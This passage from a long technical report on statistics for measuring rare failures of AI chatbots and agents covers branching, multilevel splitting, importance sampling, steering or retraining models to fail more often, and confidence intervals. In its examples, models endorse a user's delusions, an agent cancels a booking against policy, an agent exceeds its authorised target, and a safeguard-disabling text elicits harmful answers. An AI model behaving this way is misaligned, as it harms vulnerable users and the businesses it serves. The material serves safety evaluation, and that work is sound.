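| 20 | 41 | 820 | 421 | 122 | 51 |

At a ρ of 0.3, three branches per prefix give a third more information than complete runs using the same compute, but 20 branches per prefix give much less than complete runs. At a ρ of 0.8, any number of branches gives less information than complete runs.

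For the failure rate over all 50 turns, a ρ of 0.8 may well be realistic. If the hazard is constant, about four fifths of the failures occur in the first 40 turns. A prefix that has already failed counts as a failure in all its branches, and that alone gives a ρ of 0.80. Branching at turn 40 is worthwhile if the risk is concentrated in the last ten turns. For example, if one prefix in ten had a 20% risk in those turns and there were no other failures, ρ would be 0.18 and about four branches per prefix would be best.

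The table assigns every turn the same cost, but many providers charge for rereading the history at every turn. If the cost of a turn grows in proportion to the length of the history, the last ten turns cost more than half as much as the first 40, so late branches save less than the table suggests.

### Rewriting one message

Branches can also test whether changing one message alters the rest of a conversation. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) did this with SIM-VAIL, its test of chatbots on simulated vulnerable users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 user profiles, each combining one of five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or depression, with one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each profile talked to each of 9 chatbots 3 times, for a total of 810 conversations of at most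 10 turns. Judge models scored every conversation and every turn from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour.

The intraclass correlation across the three repeats was 0.75, so repeated conversations usually received similar scores. But this calculation grouped the conversations into 270 combinations of profile and chatbot, so part of the correlation reflects differences between chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest and Grok-4 scored highest. A developer who tests a single chatbot therefore can't use 0.75 as ρ for that chatbot.

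For the branching experiments, Weilnhammer and colleagues took the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 and had another turn after it. They kept everything before the change the same and ran two experiments:

- **Changing the user's message.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the message before the bad reply so that the user sounded less certain and more open to help. The chatbot then wrote new replies to both the original message and the rewritten one.
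- **Changing the chatbot's reply.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the bad reply into a safer one. The simulated user and the chatbot then continued from both the original reply and the rewritten one, for five more turns.

Rewriting the chatbot's reply still had an effect five turns later. This effect seemed to last longer than that of a single sycophantic answer in Simhi and colleagues' data, perhaps because SIM-VAIL's simulated user can respond to a calmer reply with a calmer message. The rewrites were also deliberately safer, so they probably differed more from the originals than two ordinary replies to the same message would differ from each other.

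The paper gives two different counts for these experiments: 518 branched conversations in the methods section and 482 in the results figure. The 518 excludes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only two suitable conversations, and one conversation that first reached the threshold at turn 9. The most likely explanation for the difference is that 518 conversations entered the experiments and 482 produced complete results, but this is an inference. If so, the sample size for the results is 482, and 36 conversations (7%) dropped out. If those 36 were unusual, for example because the chatbot refused to continue, the measured effect could be slightly off.

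### Would the scores have fallen anyway?

A conversation that has just received a very bad score will probably score better next time, even if nobody intervenes. Suppose a chatbot's replies to a certain message score 5 on average, where higher is worse, but one reply scores 8. A new reply to the same message will still score 5 on average, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, a rewrite that had no effect would appear to improve the score by 3 points. This is called regression to the mean, and it affects any experiment that selects its starting points for their high scores.

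The judge's scores add to the problem, because a reply can also get a 7 when the judge scores it harshly. When 27 doctors rated 375 turns from SIM-VAIL, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.49 with the judge's scores. The correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same turn was 0.41.

Weilnhammer and colleagues dealt with this by also generating new text from the unchanged message. Regression to the mean lowers the scores in both branches equally, so the difference between them measures the effect of the rewrite. The surveyor's conversation needs the same control. Suppose the developer adds a warning to the system prompt at turn 30 and the next continuation passes. This is weak evidence that the warning helped, because 6 of the 20 branches without it also passed.

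The experiment estimates what happens if someone replaces a bad reply with a good one, which is useful to a company that plans to install a filter. It doesn't estimate how often the target model recovers unaided, and the control can't show whether the model would ever have written the safer reply itself. If the model would write such a reply only once in a thousand attempts, replacing a bad reply could have a large effect even though the model would rarely recover on its own.

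To study natural recovery, the developer can have the target model write, say, 50 replies to the surveyor's message at turn 23. The developer then sorts them into replies that keep the objections and replies that drop them, and generates several continuations from each reply. The replies share the same history and differ only by chance, so a difference in later failures is an effect of the replies. This works only if both kinds of reply occur reasonably often.

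The SIM-VAIL experiments apparently generated one branch of each kind per conversation, which is enough to estimate an average effect but not to show which individual conversations the rewrite would have saved. The average applies only to conversations that had already gone wrong, with chatbots from 2025 or earlier. The significance tests compared the two branches of each conversation and treated the conversations as independent. But they came from at most 240 combinations of profile and chatbot, so the results may be somewhat less certain than the tests suggest.

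### Branching at chosen user turns

Nakash and colleagues use branches to find more failures for the same money. Their method, DIVERT, tests customer-service agents, which are language models that can change bookings or orders. It works as follows:

1. The software makes several complete runs of each task and saves the state before every user message.
2. A language model reads a complete run and picks the user message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most without changing what the user wants.
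3. It writes three alternatives to this message, with instructions to challenge the agent in a new way.
4. The software converts the messages to embeddings, keeps the alternative least similar to the original and continues the run from there.

In one example, a customer without travel insurance wanted to cancel a flight. The agent refused in the original run, as the rules required. In the branch, the customer gave an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancelled the booking even though the airline's records showed no insurance. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) describes another test of agents that use tools, which also includes alternative interventions at branch points.

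DIVERT saves tokens because it doesn't regenerate the shared beginning of each conversation. On the airline tasks, the agent wrote an average of 3,273 tokens per conversation instead of 4,069, about 20% fewer. The total saving was about 930 of 5,764 tokens, or 16%, after subtracting the tokens used to choose and write new messages. Ordinary repeated runs can't share a beginning like this, because their identical openings made up only 0.5% to 0.6% of their tokens.

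With two complete runs and four branches per task, the method also found at least one failure in 43 of 50 airline tasks, compared with 40 for six complete runs per task. Another comparison shows which steps helped. It gave each plan 12 conversations per task and averaged the results over the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

| Plan | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with a failure |
|---|---|---|
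| 12 complete runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 runs and 4 branches, ordinary user messages | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with challenging messages | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, keeping the least similar message | 16.2 | 81 |

Branches with ordinary user messages found failures in fewer tasks than complete runs did. The variance formula predicts this, because branches from the same prefix tend to have the same outcome. With the challenging messages, branches found failures in more tasks than complete runs did. But over half of the gain in failures per token came from branching at chosen points, before the challenging messages were added.

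These agents failed very often, so we can learn little from the results about a failure that occurs in 2% of runs. We calculate from the published token counts that about 58% of the complete airline runs failed when each task had two such runs. When each task also had two branches, about 63% of the branches failed. A branch was therefore only slightly more likely to fail than a complete run on these tasks, and much of its advantage was that it cost less to run.

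### Why these failures don't give a natural rate

DIVERT deliberately produces user messages that would otherwise be rare, so the failure rate among its branches does not measure the failure rate in ordinary conversations. The difference between the two rates depends on how strongly the unusual messages affect the target model.

Suppose the developer branches the surveyor's conversation at turn 20. In ordinary runs, he claims at this point that a professor has confirmed his theory in 1% of cases. The branching method produces that claim in half of its branches. If 40% of the branches with the claim fail and 2% of the others do, 200 branches contain 42 failures, or 21%. The natural rate from this prefix is

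0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.4%,

so the raw share is almost nine times too high.

The developer can correct it by weighting each branch:

*w*(*u*) = U(*u* | history) / G(*u* | history)

Here U is the probability that the ordinary simulated user would write message *u*, and G is the probability that the branching method would. Each branch with the professor gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each of the others gets 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. The weighted share of failures is (40 × 0.02 + 2 × 1.98)/200, which is again 2.4%. The 40 failures with the professor contribute only a sixth of this estimate and the other 2 contribute the rest, so the corrected rate is far less certain than if all 42 failures had equal weight.

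*ForkGRPO* (2026), a training method for language models, uses a simple form of this weighting. It keeps a random quarter of its intermediate states and weights each by the inverse of that share, so each counts four times. This works because the chance of selection is known exactly.

DIVERT's probabilities are much harder to determine. A message chosen as the least similar of three has a different probability from one drawn at random, and the exact wording of any long message is extremely unlikely under both U and G. The developer could sort messages into types, as in the example with the professor, and use a large sample of ordinary messages to estimate how common each type is. Weighting still can't account for a natural message that the branching method never produces.

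The choice of turn adds another bias. The model that picks the turn reads the whole conversation, including what happened afterwards, and looks for a point where a change would matter, so the chosen turns are not typical. A developer that wants a natural rate can avoid weights by fixing the branching turn in advance and letting the ordinary simulated user continue. This finds fewer failures per token. For very rare failures, the developer would have to branch repeatedly towards the failure and keep track of the probability of each step.

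## How can failures too rare for plain sampling be measured?

A developer would need about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one of 100,000 conversations. At $2 per run, those runs would cost $600,000 and might produce only one transcript of the failure. Estimating the rate with a typical error of 25% would take 1.6 million runs. Yet a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day would fail this way about ten times daily.

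Methods that need fewer runs fall into three families. Multilevel splitting branches the conversations that are already going wrong. Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects the count. Extrapolation measures how failure probabilities vary between scenarios and projects the pattern to scenarios that nobody has run. Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas to language models, but their tests cover single outputs, not conversations between two speakers.

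### Multilevel splitting

Splitting replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. Suppose the judge scores the severity of every reply to the surveyor, and the developer sets three levels in advance. At level 1 the target model praises the pattern without objection, at level 2 it suggests that the experts have overlooked something, and level 3 is the endorsement that counts as a failure. The test then runs as follows:

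1. The developer generates 200 conversations from the opening and saves each one at the first turn that reaches level 1.
2. It picks starting points at random from the saved conversations, generates 200 continuations and saves those that reach level 2.
3. It generates 200 continuations from these and counts how many reach level 3.
4. It multiplies the three shares.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the general formula, which for three levels is

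Pr(failure) = Pr(level 1) × Pr(level 2 | level 1) × Pr(level 3 | level 2).

If each of the three stages has a probability of 10%, the failure rate is 0.1%. With 200 runs per stage, the relative standard error of one stage is √(0.9/(200 × 0.1)), or 21%. For independent stages the squares of these errors roughly add up, so the estimated failure rate has a relative standard error of about 37%. With 600 plain runs the relative standard error would be about 129%, and more than half of such tests would contain no failures. Plain sampling would need about 7,400 runs to match the splitting test.

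Splitting's advantage over plain sampling grows as failures become rarer. If a failure has five stages, and 10% of the runs at each stage reach the next level, the failure rate is one in 100,000. Splitting can estimate that rate with an error of about 47% using 200 runs per stage, or 1,000 in total. Plain sampling would need about 440,000 runs for the same error. Most of the splitting runs also start partway through a conversation, so they need less computation.

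### When the levels give no warning

These figures assume that every saved conversation has the same chance of reaching the next level, but in practice some will be closer to failure than others. About 20 of the first 200 runs reach level 1, so each of those 20 supplies about ten of the next 200 continuations. If the correlation between continuations of the same conversation is 0.3, the 200 continuations give only as much information as 54 independent ones, and the error of the three-stage estimate rises from 37% to about 61%. The estimate is still right on average, but the simple formula overstates its precision. A developer can instead repeat the whole procedure several times from new openings and calculate the standard error from the spread of the results.

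The severity score also has to predict failure. Suppose again that the failure rate is 0.1%, but that in half the failures the target model objects until it suddenly tells the surveyor that he is right. Such a run passes all three levels in one turn. These runs have a probability of 0.05%, so the 200 first-stage runs include one only about 10% of the time. The other 90% of tests typically put the failure rate at about 0.05%, half its true value. When a sudden failure does appear, it alone adds 0.5 percentage points, which makes the estimate more than five times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average over many tests, but that is of little help to a developer who can run only one.

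Branching from a few ordinary failed runs can show how much warning there was before each failure, but if only one run in 100,000 fails, the developer may not have any failed runs to examine.

### Splitting single texts

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, tested a version of splitting that keeps the number of stories constant. The software might start 100 stories, each with a weight of 1/100. At regular checkpoints, it sorts the unfinished stories into bins and assigns each occupied bin the same number of stories. If ten bins are occupied and one contains a single story, the software replaces that story with ten copies, each with a weight of 1/1,000. It removes stories from crowded bins and raises the weights of those that remain to compensate. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the finished stories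 that fail. This estimate is correct on average for any choice of bins, but badly chosen bins make it very imprecise.

In their main test, Liu and colleagues used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and counted the stories that a classifier rated as toxic. For one opening, about a million plain samples gave a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. They then estimated this rate from 14,336 samples, repeating the estimate 40 times for each way of forming the bins. The estimates and spreads below are per 100,000 stories.

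| Basis for the bins | Average estimate | Spread of single estimates | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
| Severity score of the unfinished story | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Model's internal state at the latest token, then severity | 1.19 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| The same, using two layers of the model | 1.25 | 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Internal state averaged over all tokens, then severity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

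Splitting on severity alone was worse than not splitting. Liu and colleagues explain that the severity score measures how toxic a story already is, which early on is a poor predictor of how it will end. The model's internal state was a better early predictor, so the most efficient versions used it for the first part of the story and severity for the rest. The surveyor's test could have the same problem, since a polite compliment at turn 3 may not predict how the conversation will end.

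Even the best version only halved the number of samples needed. The paper gives an error of 1.0% for the version with the average of 1.25, but that figure compares the average of 40 estimates with the reference. A single estimate was typically off by more than the rate being estimated. The reference is based on about 13 toxic stories, which gives it a relative standard error of 28%, so agreement to within 1% is partly luck.

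The paper also tested replies to harmful requests from models of about 7 and 8 billion parameters. In three categories reported for Llama-3.1-8B, reference rates from 10,000 samples ranged from 0.25% to 3.8%. The weighted ensemble used 1,024 samples per estimate, and its averages over five repeats differed from the reference rates by 14% to 26% of their values. These failures are common enough that plain sampling is a competitive alternative. For the category with a 2.6% rate, the average of five plain estimates of the same size would have a standard error of about 9% of that rate, while the weighted ensemble's average was off by 14%.

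A more practical advantage of the weighted ensemble is that its estimates stay more accurate when the definition of a failure changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after the test, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 to 29 per 100,000, and recalculated the estimates from the same stories. The weighted ensemble's estimates of the new rate were off by 1% to 14%, while those from two methods designed around the original definition were off by about 60%.

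Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the numbers inside a model instead of to text. They estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's first choice, and their score is the margin by which that token leads or trails the best alternative. At each level, the software copies the survivors and slightly changes their internal numbers, which it couldn't do with words. They tested 256 tokens for each of eight kinds of input, on models with one, two or four layers, and compared their estimates with reference rates from about 4.3 billion samples. The reference rates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. At the lowest rate, even the reference samples include only about four occurrences.

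Two older methods that search for suitable inputs often gave estimates of zero. A third tended to overestimate the rarest events. The new method was closer to the truth on average, but its estimates varied more from token to token, and it did best only when the scoring penalised over- and underestimates about equally. It also samples from a fitted approximation of the model's internal states, and where that approximation was poor, some estimates were much too low. A developer who worries more about underestimating failures than overestimating them might reasonably prefer the third method.

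### Importance sampling and its weights

Importance sampling uses the same kind of weights that corrected the branches with the professor. Here the developer generates text with a modified model that fails more often, and each text gets the weight

*w* = P(text | target model) / P(text | modified model).

If half the runs fail, and each failed text is 50,000 times as likely under the modified model as under the original, each failure gets a weight of 1/50,000, or 0.00002. The weighted share of failures is then half of 0.00002, or one in 100,000.

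The weight of a text is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, and this makes long texts difficult. Suppose that at every token both models choose between a cautious word and a warm one. The target model picks each half the time, but the modified model picks the warm one 60% of the time. A warm word then multiplies the weight by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and a cautious one by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by about 4% per token. Its inverse is roughly the share of samples that still count:

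| Warm words from the modified model | After 10 tokens | After 200 tokens | After 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 0.03% | practically none |
| 51% | 99.6% | 92% | 1.8% |

The target model writes about 10,000 tokens in a 50-turn conversation. Over that length, even a change of one percentage point means that most runs contribute very little to the estimate, because a few runs have enormous weights.

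Strictly, only the weights of the failed runs matter. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show that the squared relative error of *N* samples is

((1 − *r*)/*r* + *D*/*r*) / *N*,

where *r* is the share of the modified model's runs that fail and *D* measures how unevenly the weights are spread among them. If half of 1,000 runs fail with equal weights, the relative error is 3%. If *D* is 50, it is 32%. The developer can't reliably see *D* in the results, because the modified model may hardly ever produce some of the ways in which the original fails. Those failures would have the largest weights, but they are missing from the sample, so the remaining weights look reassuringly even and the estimate is too low.

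### Making the model worse on purpose

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steer a model towards unsafe outputs. They calculate the average difference between its internal activity on unsafe and safe examples, then add it to the model's activity during text generation. To limit the weights, they can mix the steered model with the original or switch back to the original after a certain number of tokens. After the switch, both models are the same, so each further ratio is 1 and the weight stops changing.

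They tested five open models on single replies to 313 harmful requests. The method's estimates from 1,000 samples per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples, and the paper reports overall savings of 10 to 20 times. A smaller test measured sycophancy and false statements, using 20 leading questions for each. The method was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size in this test, and its advantage was largest for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

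The paper's claim that 500 samples can estimate probabilities around one in 10,000 is hard to verify against 10,000 plain samples, which contain one failure on average at that rate. The exact interval for one failure runs from 0.0003% to 0.056%. The comparison also left out requests whose plain samples contained no failure, which would happen 37% of the time at that rate. Liu and colleagues included this method in their story test and found a spread of 3.72 per 100,000 between single estimates. We calculate that plain sampling would have had a smaller spread, 2.94 per 100,000, so the method did worse in that test, though the test was run by researchers with a competing method.

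Yang and colleagues retrain the model instead of steering it. Their training rewards whatever makes the event more likely and penalises departures from the original model, more heavily when the weights become uneven. They tested models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters on texts of 10 to 50 tokens. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token, such as "Sorceress" after "Once upon a time", and the events' probabilities went down to one in a billion.

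Such simple events have reliable reference rates. The software adds up the probability of the word's first appearance at each position, so every text contributes information whether or not it contains the word. For events between one in 10 million and one in 100 million in texts of 50 tokens, the method typically needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true rate in 95% of repeats, while plain sampling needed about 92 million. Training took another 38,400 texts for each event, but even including training, the method used about 950 times less computation than plain sampling.

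For more common events, training takes more computation than it saves. In one test, the event was three words appearing in a given order within 10 tokens. When this happened in 0.26% of texts, the new method needed 96 samples and plain sampling needed 1,156, but with training included, the new method used about 60 times as much computation. The two used roughly the same amount when the event occurred in three in 100,000 texts, and at about one in a million, plain sampling used 35 times as much.

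The retraining needs a signal that can improve before the first failure occurs. If the failure is a particular word, the signal can be that word's probability. An endorsement has no such obvious measure, but Yang and colleagues suggest using a condition that the failure requires. The developer could try raising the probability of replies that agree with the surveyor. Many of these replies would be harmless, which only wastes samples, but if the signal missed a common way of endorsing him, the estimate could be much too low.

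Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method that doesn't need a second model. It cuts a finished text at a random point, writes a new ending, and accepts or rejects it by a rule that favours the rare behaviour. The weights that correct for this preference depend only on the score, so long texts don't cause the same multiplication of ratios. They applied the method to readability and text probability in a tiny story model. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it worked for moderately rare ones but found none rarer than about one in 100,000.

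### Looking for the inputs that cause failures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, change how often they use each input rather than changing the model. They turned nine school mathematics problems into templates, each with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers. Their software starts with random combinations, finds which values go with wrong answers, and chooses those values more often over ten rounds. Each combination's weight is its original probability divided by its new probability, so the weight doesn't grow with the length of the answer.

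The method works when failures cluster. In one template, the fraction 2/7 accounted for about 82% of one model's errors. The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, but no other combination of model and template exceeded a factor of about 17. Most estimates had relative standard errors of a few percent or less. The failure rates quoted in the text range from 0.025% to 2.6%, well above the 0.001% that "five nines" implies.

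Kim and colleagues counted an answer as wrong only if the majority vote over several attempts was wrong. The 156-fold saving came from votes over 16 attempts and almost disappeared with four. A majority vote hides the occasional errors the developer is looking for.

The same approach could still help if rare endorsements depend on the persona. Suppose 2% of users haven't slept for days, and the target model endorses their discoveries in one of 2,000 conversations but never fails with anyone else. The overall failure rate is then one in 100,000. If the developer makes 80% of its simulated users sleepless, a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure takes about 7,500 runs instead of 300,000. The developer can then weight the results to correct for the changed mix of users. But it can't know that the model never fails with other users. Even if its 1,500 runs with them showed no failures, they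 would rule out only failure rates above about 0.2%, which is 200 times the overall rate it set out to measure.

### Extrapolating from many scenarios

Extrapolation uses the failure probabilities of many scenarios to predict how bad the worst of a much larger number will be. If the developer will meet *n* new scenarios from the same population, the chance that at least one has a failure probability above τ is

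1 − Pr(*p*(*s*) ≤ τ)ⁿ.

Suppose the developer has measured 1,000 scenarios, of which 100 fail more often than once in a million runs and 10 of those fail more often than once in 100,000. The share of scenarios above the threshold falls tenfold when the threshold rises tenfold. If this pattern continues, 0.01% of scenarios fail more than once in 1,000 runs, and 10,000 new scenarios have a 63% chance of including at least one of them. If the share instead falls twentyfold at each further step, the chance is only 22%. Ten scenarios above the higher threshold are too few to tell which pattern is right. The average failure rate is just as uncertain, because under the first pattern every tenfold range of failure rates contributes equally to it, including ranges the developer has never observed.

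Jones and colleagues (2025) developed this approach for language models. According to Dorman and colleagues, Jones's team projected from a small set of test prompts to a much larger set for Claude 3 and 3.5. Measuring each prompt's failure probability by repeated sampling took a lot of compute, so, according to Angell and colleagues, the team instead used the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful text. This substitute can miss a prompt that makes the model produce harmful text with different wording.

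Angell and colleagues propose their steering method as a better source of these probabilities. They estimated the probabilities for 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests and used a random 30% to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and, with 25 paraphrases per request, practically every request appeared in both. Harmless changes in wording often shifted the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so testing only one wording of a scenario can be misleading.

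### Adding the second speaker

| Method | Tested on | What a simulated conversation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Single stories and replies | Saved states of both speakers, and a score that predicts failure from an unfinished conversation |
| Activation-based splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | One next token | A way to turn altered internal numbers back into a real conversation |
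| Steering (Angell and colleagues) | Single replies | Token probabilities from both versions of the target model, and steering in only a few turns |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | Single texts of up to 50 tokens | Training with the simulated user in the loop, and a signal for endorsements |
| Rewritten endings (Dorman and colleagues) | Single texts | New endings written by both speakers, and a score for whole conversations |
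| Failure-prone inputs (Kim and colleagues) | Single answers, combined by vote | Scenarios described by traits with known frequencies |
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Single replies | A failure probability for each of many scenarios |

Angell and colleagues give a formula for importance sampling of conversations, and its weight includes only the target model's replies. The simulated user follows the same rules whichever version of the target it talks to, so its probabilities cancel out. Long conversations can still make the weights unstable. Steering a single reply in the middle of the conversation would keep the weights far more stable than steering all 50, but it would miss any failure that needs steering at some other turn.

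A developer who rents its target model can't steer it, retrain it or see its internal state. It can still use splitting by a judge's score, choose scenarios by their traits, or do both. Splitting uses the ordinary simulated user throughout, so it estimates the natural failure rate, unlike branches that start from deliberately provocative messages.

Before trusting such an estimate, the developer can try the method on something common enough to check. If the target model suggests in 2% of conversations that the experts have overlooked something, a splitting test aimed at that remark should give about the same rate as a few thousand plain runs. A clear disagreement would reveal a bad score or a programming error with little computation, though agreement wouldn't prove that the later levels work.

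At these rates, the judge's false alarms can easily outnumber the real failures. In a splitting test, the last stage might contain 20 flagged conversations, few enough to read. However, the method multiplies high-scoring conversations, so one that the judge misread at level 1 can have dozens of descendants by the end. The developer therefore has to check the saved conversations at every level as well as the final failures.

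## How should a rare escalation be reported?

A report of a rare escalation should give the number of failures, the number of runs and a confidence interval, and describe the scenarios, turn limit, simulated user and judge. Published tests use different conventions for error bars, so bars that look alike can mean different things. Even a correct interval accounts only for random sampling variation, not for the judge's mistakes, the choice of which results to publish, or the differences between simulated and real users.

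### What published error bars measure

In Bloom, a language model invents scenarios for a chosen behaviour, and a judge scores each run from 1 to 10. Gupta and colleagues report the share of runs that score 7 or more, which they call the elicitation rate. For each model and behaviour they generated three sets of 100 runs, and their error bar is the standard deviation (SD) of the three rates.

This bar shows how much the rate varies from one set of 100 runs to the next. A confidence interval shows how far the average of the three sets may be from the true rate. If the rates roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% interval is

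average ± 4.30 × SD/√3, or about average ± 2.5 SD.

The factor is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because three values give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. The true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one. A range of one standard deviation on either side of the mean, which a reader might mistake for a 95% interval, contains the true rate only 77% of the time.

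The error bar is least useful for rare failures. At a true rate of 2%, all three sets would have the same number of failures about 5% of the time, so the SD would be zero and the bar would have zero length. If each set had 2 failures, for example, the Wilson interval for the combined 6 failures in 300 runs would still be 0.9% to 4.3%.

In the chart that Anthropic published with Bloom, Claude Opus 4.5 has a rate of 0.00 for delusional sycophancy, the behaviour closest to endorsing the surveyor's discovery. If the chart averages all 300 runs, 0.00 could mean no failures or one, because one in 300 also rounds to 0.00. The exact interval extends to 1.2% for no failures and 1.8% for one. Kimi K2 Thinking has a rate of 0.02, which probably means about 6 failures. By Fisher's test, the difference between 6 and 0 would be significant (*p* = 0.03), but the difference between 6 and 1 would not (*p*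 = 0.12). Reporting the number of failures and the number of runs would let readers distinguish these cases.

Unlike repeated runs of a fixed list, each Bloom set contains newly invented scenarios, so the variation between sets includes the luck of which scenarios came up. This advantage depends on the diversity setting. At a diversity of 0.2, a set of 50 runs has only ten distinct scenarios plus four variants of each, and a scenario and its variants should count as one group.

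Gupta and colleagues ask users to cite every Bloom result together with its "seed", which in Bloom is a configuration file that names the models and settings at every stage, not a random-number seed. The choice of simulated user alone can change the result a lot. In their test, a model with a hidden instruction to become increasingly peppy scored about 6 points higher than the ordinary model with most simulated users, but about 1 point higher with GPT-5 as the simulated user.

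ImpactBench instead uses one conversation of at most six turns for each scenario and target model. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues calculate their intervals with a bootstrap that keeps together all the conversations for the same metric, or behaviour being tested. Across ten models, the target avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of conversations, with a 95% interval of 50.4% to 55.6%.

They describe this interval as conditional on the saved conversations and judgments. This slightly understates what the interval covers, because random differences between runs also make results vary more across metrics. The bootstrap captures that variation but misses any error that affects all metrics alike, such as one from an overly strict judge. Six-turn conversations also can't show an escalation that takes twenty turns.

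Companies vary in how much detail they publish alongside a result. For multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic published a chart with 95% confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and Claude Opus 4.1 in 56%. Summaries of system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, often describe such results in words. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5's multi-turn behaviour as in line with that of Opus 4.8 in the July 2026 card, and writes in a September 2026 card that Claude Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn testing.

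Saying that a new version's rate of a rare failure is "in line" with the old one's means little without the number of runs. Even with 200 runs of each version, a fall from 2% to 1% would usually go undetected, and the two versions would look "in line".

A reader also needs to know whether a percentage counts replies or whole conversations before comparing it with a failure rate per run. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card addendum on sensitive conversations uses a measure called not_unsafe, for which language models check whether the target's output breaks the company's rules.

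In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a test of whether an agent given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. A result of zero would be compatible with rates up to 7.1% if there were 50 cases, but only up to 0.4% if there were 1,000. A September 2026 update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) correctly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. With the number of cases, readers could calculate an upper limit on Astra's rate, at least for the setting that OpenAI tested.

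### A bound for one distribution of conversations

An interval always refers to a population of conversations, which few tests define exactly. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) define theirs exactly in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*. Their main test covers 68 harmful aims, 28 in chemistry and biology and 40 in cybercrime. For each aim, they collected 100 related but milder questions and wrote rules for drawing a sequence of them at random. They drew 50 sequences per rule and aim, had GPT-4o judge whether any reply gave away the harmful information, and calculated a Clopper–Pearson interval.

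The table shows their results for two models on cybercrime. Each entry is a range from the median lower end to the median upper end across the 40 aims.

| Rule for drawing the questions | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with a text meant to disable safeguards before a fifth of them | 2.8% to 20.5% | 72.1% to 93.5% |
| A chain of related questions | 12.3% to 37.1% | 47.2% to 75.3% |
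| A chain that ends close to the harmful aim | 19.5% to 46.7% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| Each question depends on whether the model refused the last | 19.5% to 46.7% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

The random rule produced the fewest failures from Claude Sonnet 4 and the most from DeepSeek-R1, although the questions came from the same lists, so you can't summarize how risky either model is in conversation with a single number.

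We can see why from the definition. If D(γ) is the probability of drawing sequence γ, and *p*(γ) is the probability that the model fails on it, the interval estimates

*p*(D) = Σ D(γ) · *p*(γ).

A different rule puts different weights on the same *p*(γ). Suppose a model fails in half of all conversations of one kind and never in any other. If that kind makes up 1% of the test, the test's failure rate is 0.5%. If it makes up 30% of real use, the failure rate in real use is 15%. More draws from the test would only estimate the 0.5% more precisely.

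A bound estimated on one population of conversations applies to another only if we assume a limit on how much the two populations differ. If no conversation is more than *c* times as likely in real use as in the test, the real failure rate is at most *c* times the test's rate. This rarely helps with long conversations, because *c* compounds with each message. If each user message may be up to 10% more likely in real use than in the test, *c* is 1.8 after six messages and 117 after fifty.

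Wang and colleagues overstate what an interval guarantees. They write that a lower end of 0.4 means that at least 40% of the possible sequences can cause a catastrophic reply. This is true if all sequences are equally likely. Under their other rules, a few likely sequences could account for the whole 40%.

The developer's population is harder to specify because a language model generates the surveyor's messages during each conversation. The population depends on that model's version, prompt and temperature. If the provider replaces that model, the old interval no longer applies, even if the target model is unchanged.

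### When the judge is wrong

All these intervals estimate how often the judge reports a failure. Let *s* be the judge's sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags, and let *f* be its false-positive rate, the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge reports failures at a rate of

*q* = *s* · *p* + *f* · (1 − *p*).

Suppose that *p* is 0.5%, *s* is 90% and *f* is 1%. The judge then flags 0.45% + 0.995%, or about 1.4%, of runs, which is almost three times the true rate. More than two thirds of the flagged runs are false alarms. A larger test narrows the interval around 1.4%, until it excludes the true rate of 0.5%.

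Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests for rare diseases. Their usual remedy, the Rogan–Gladen correction, solves the equation for *p*:

*p̂* = (*q̂* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*),

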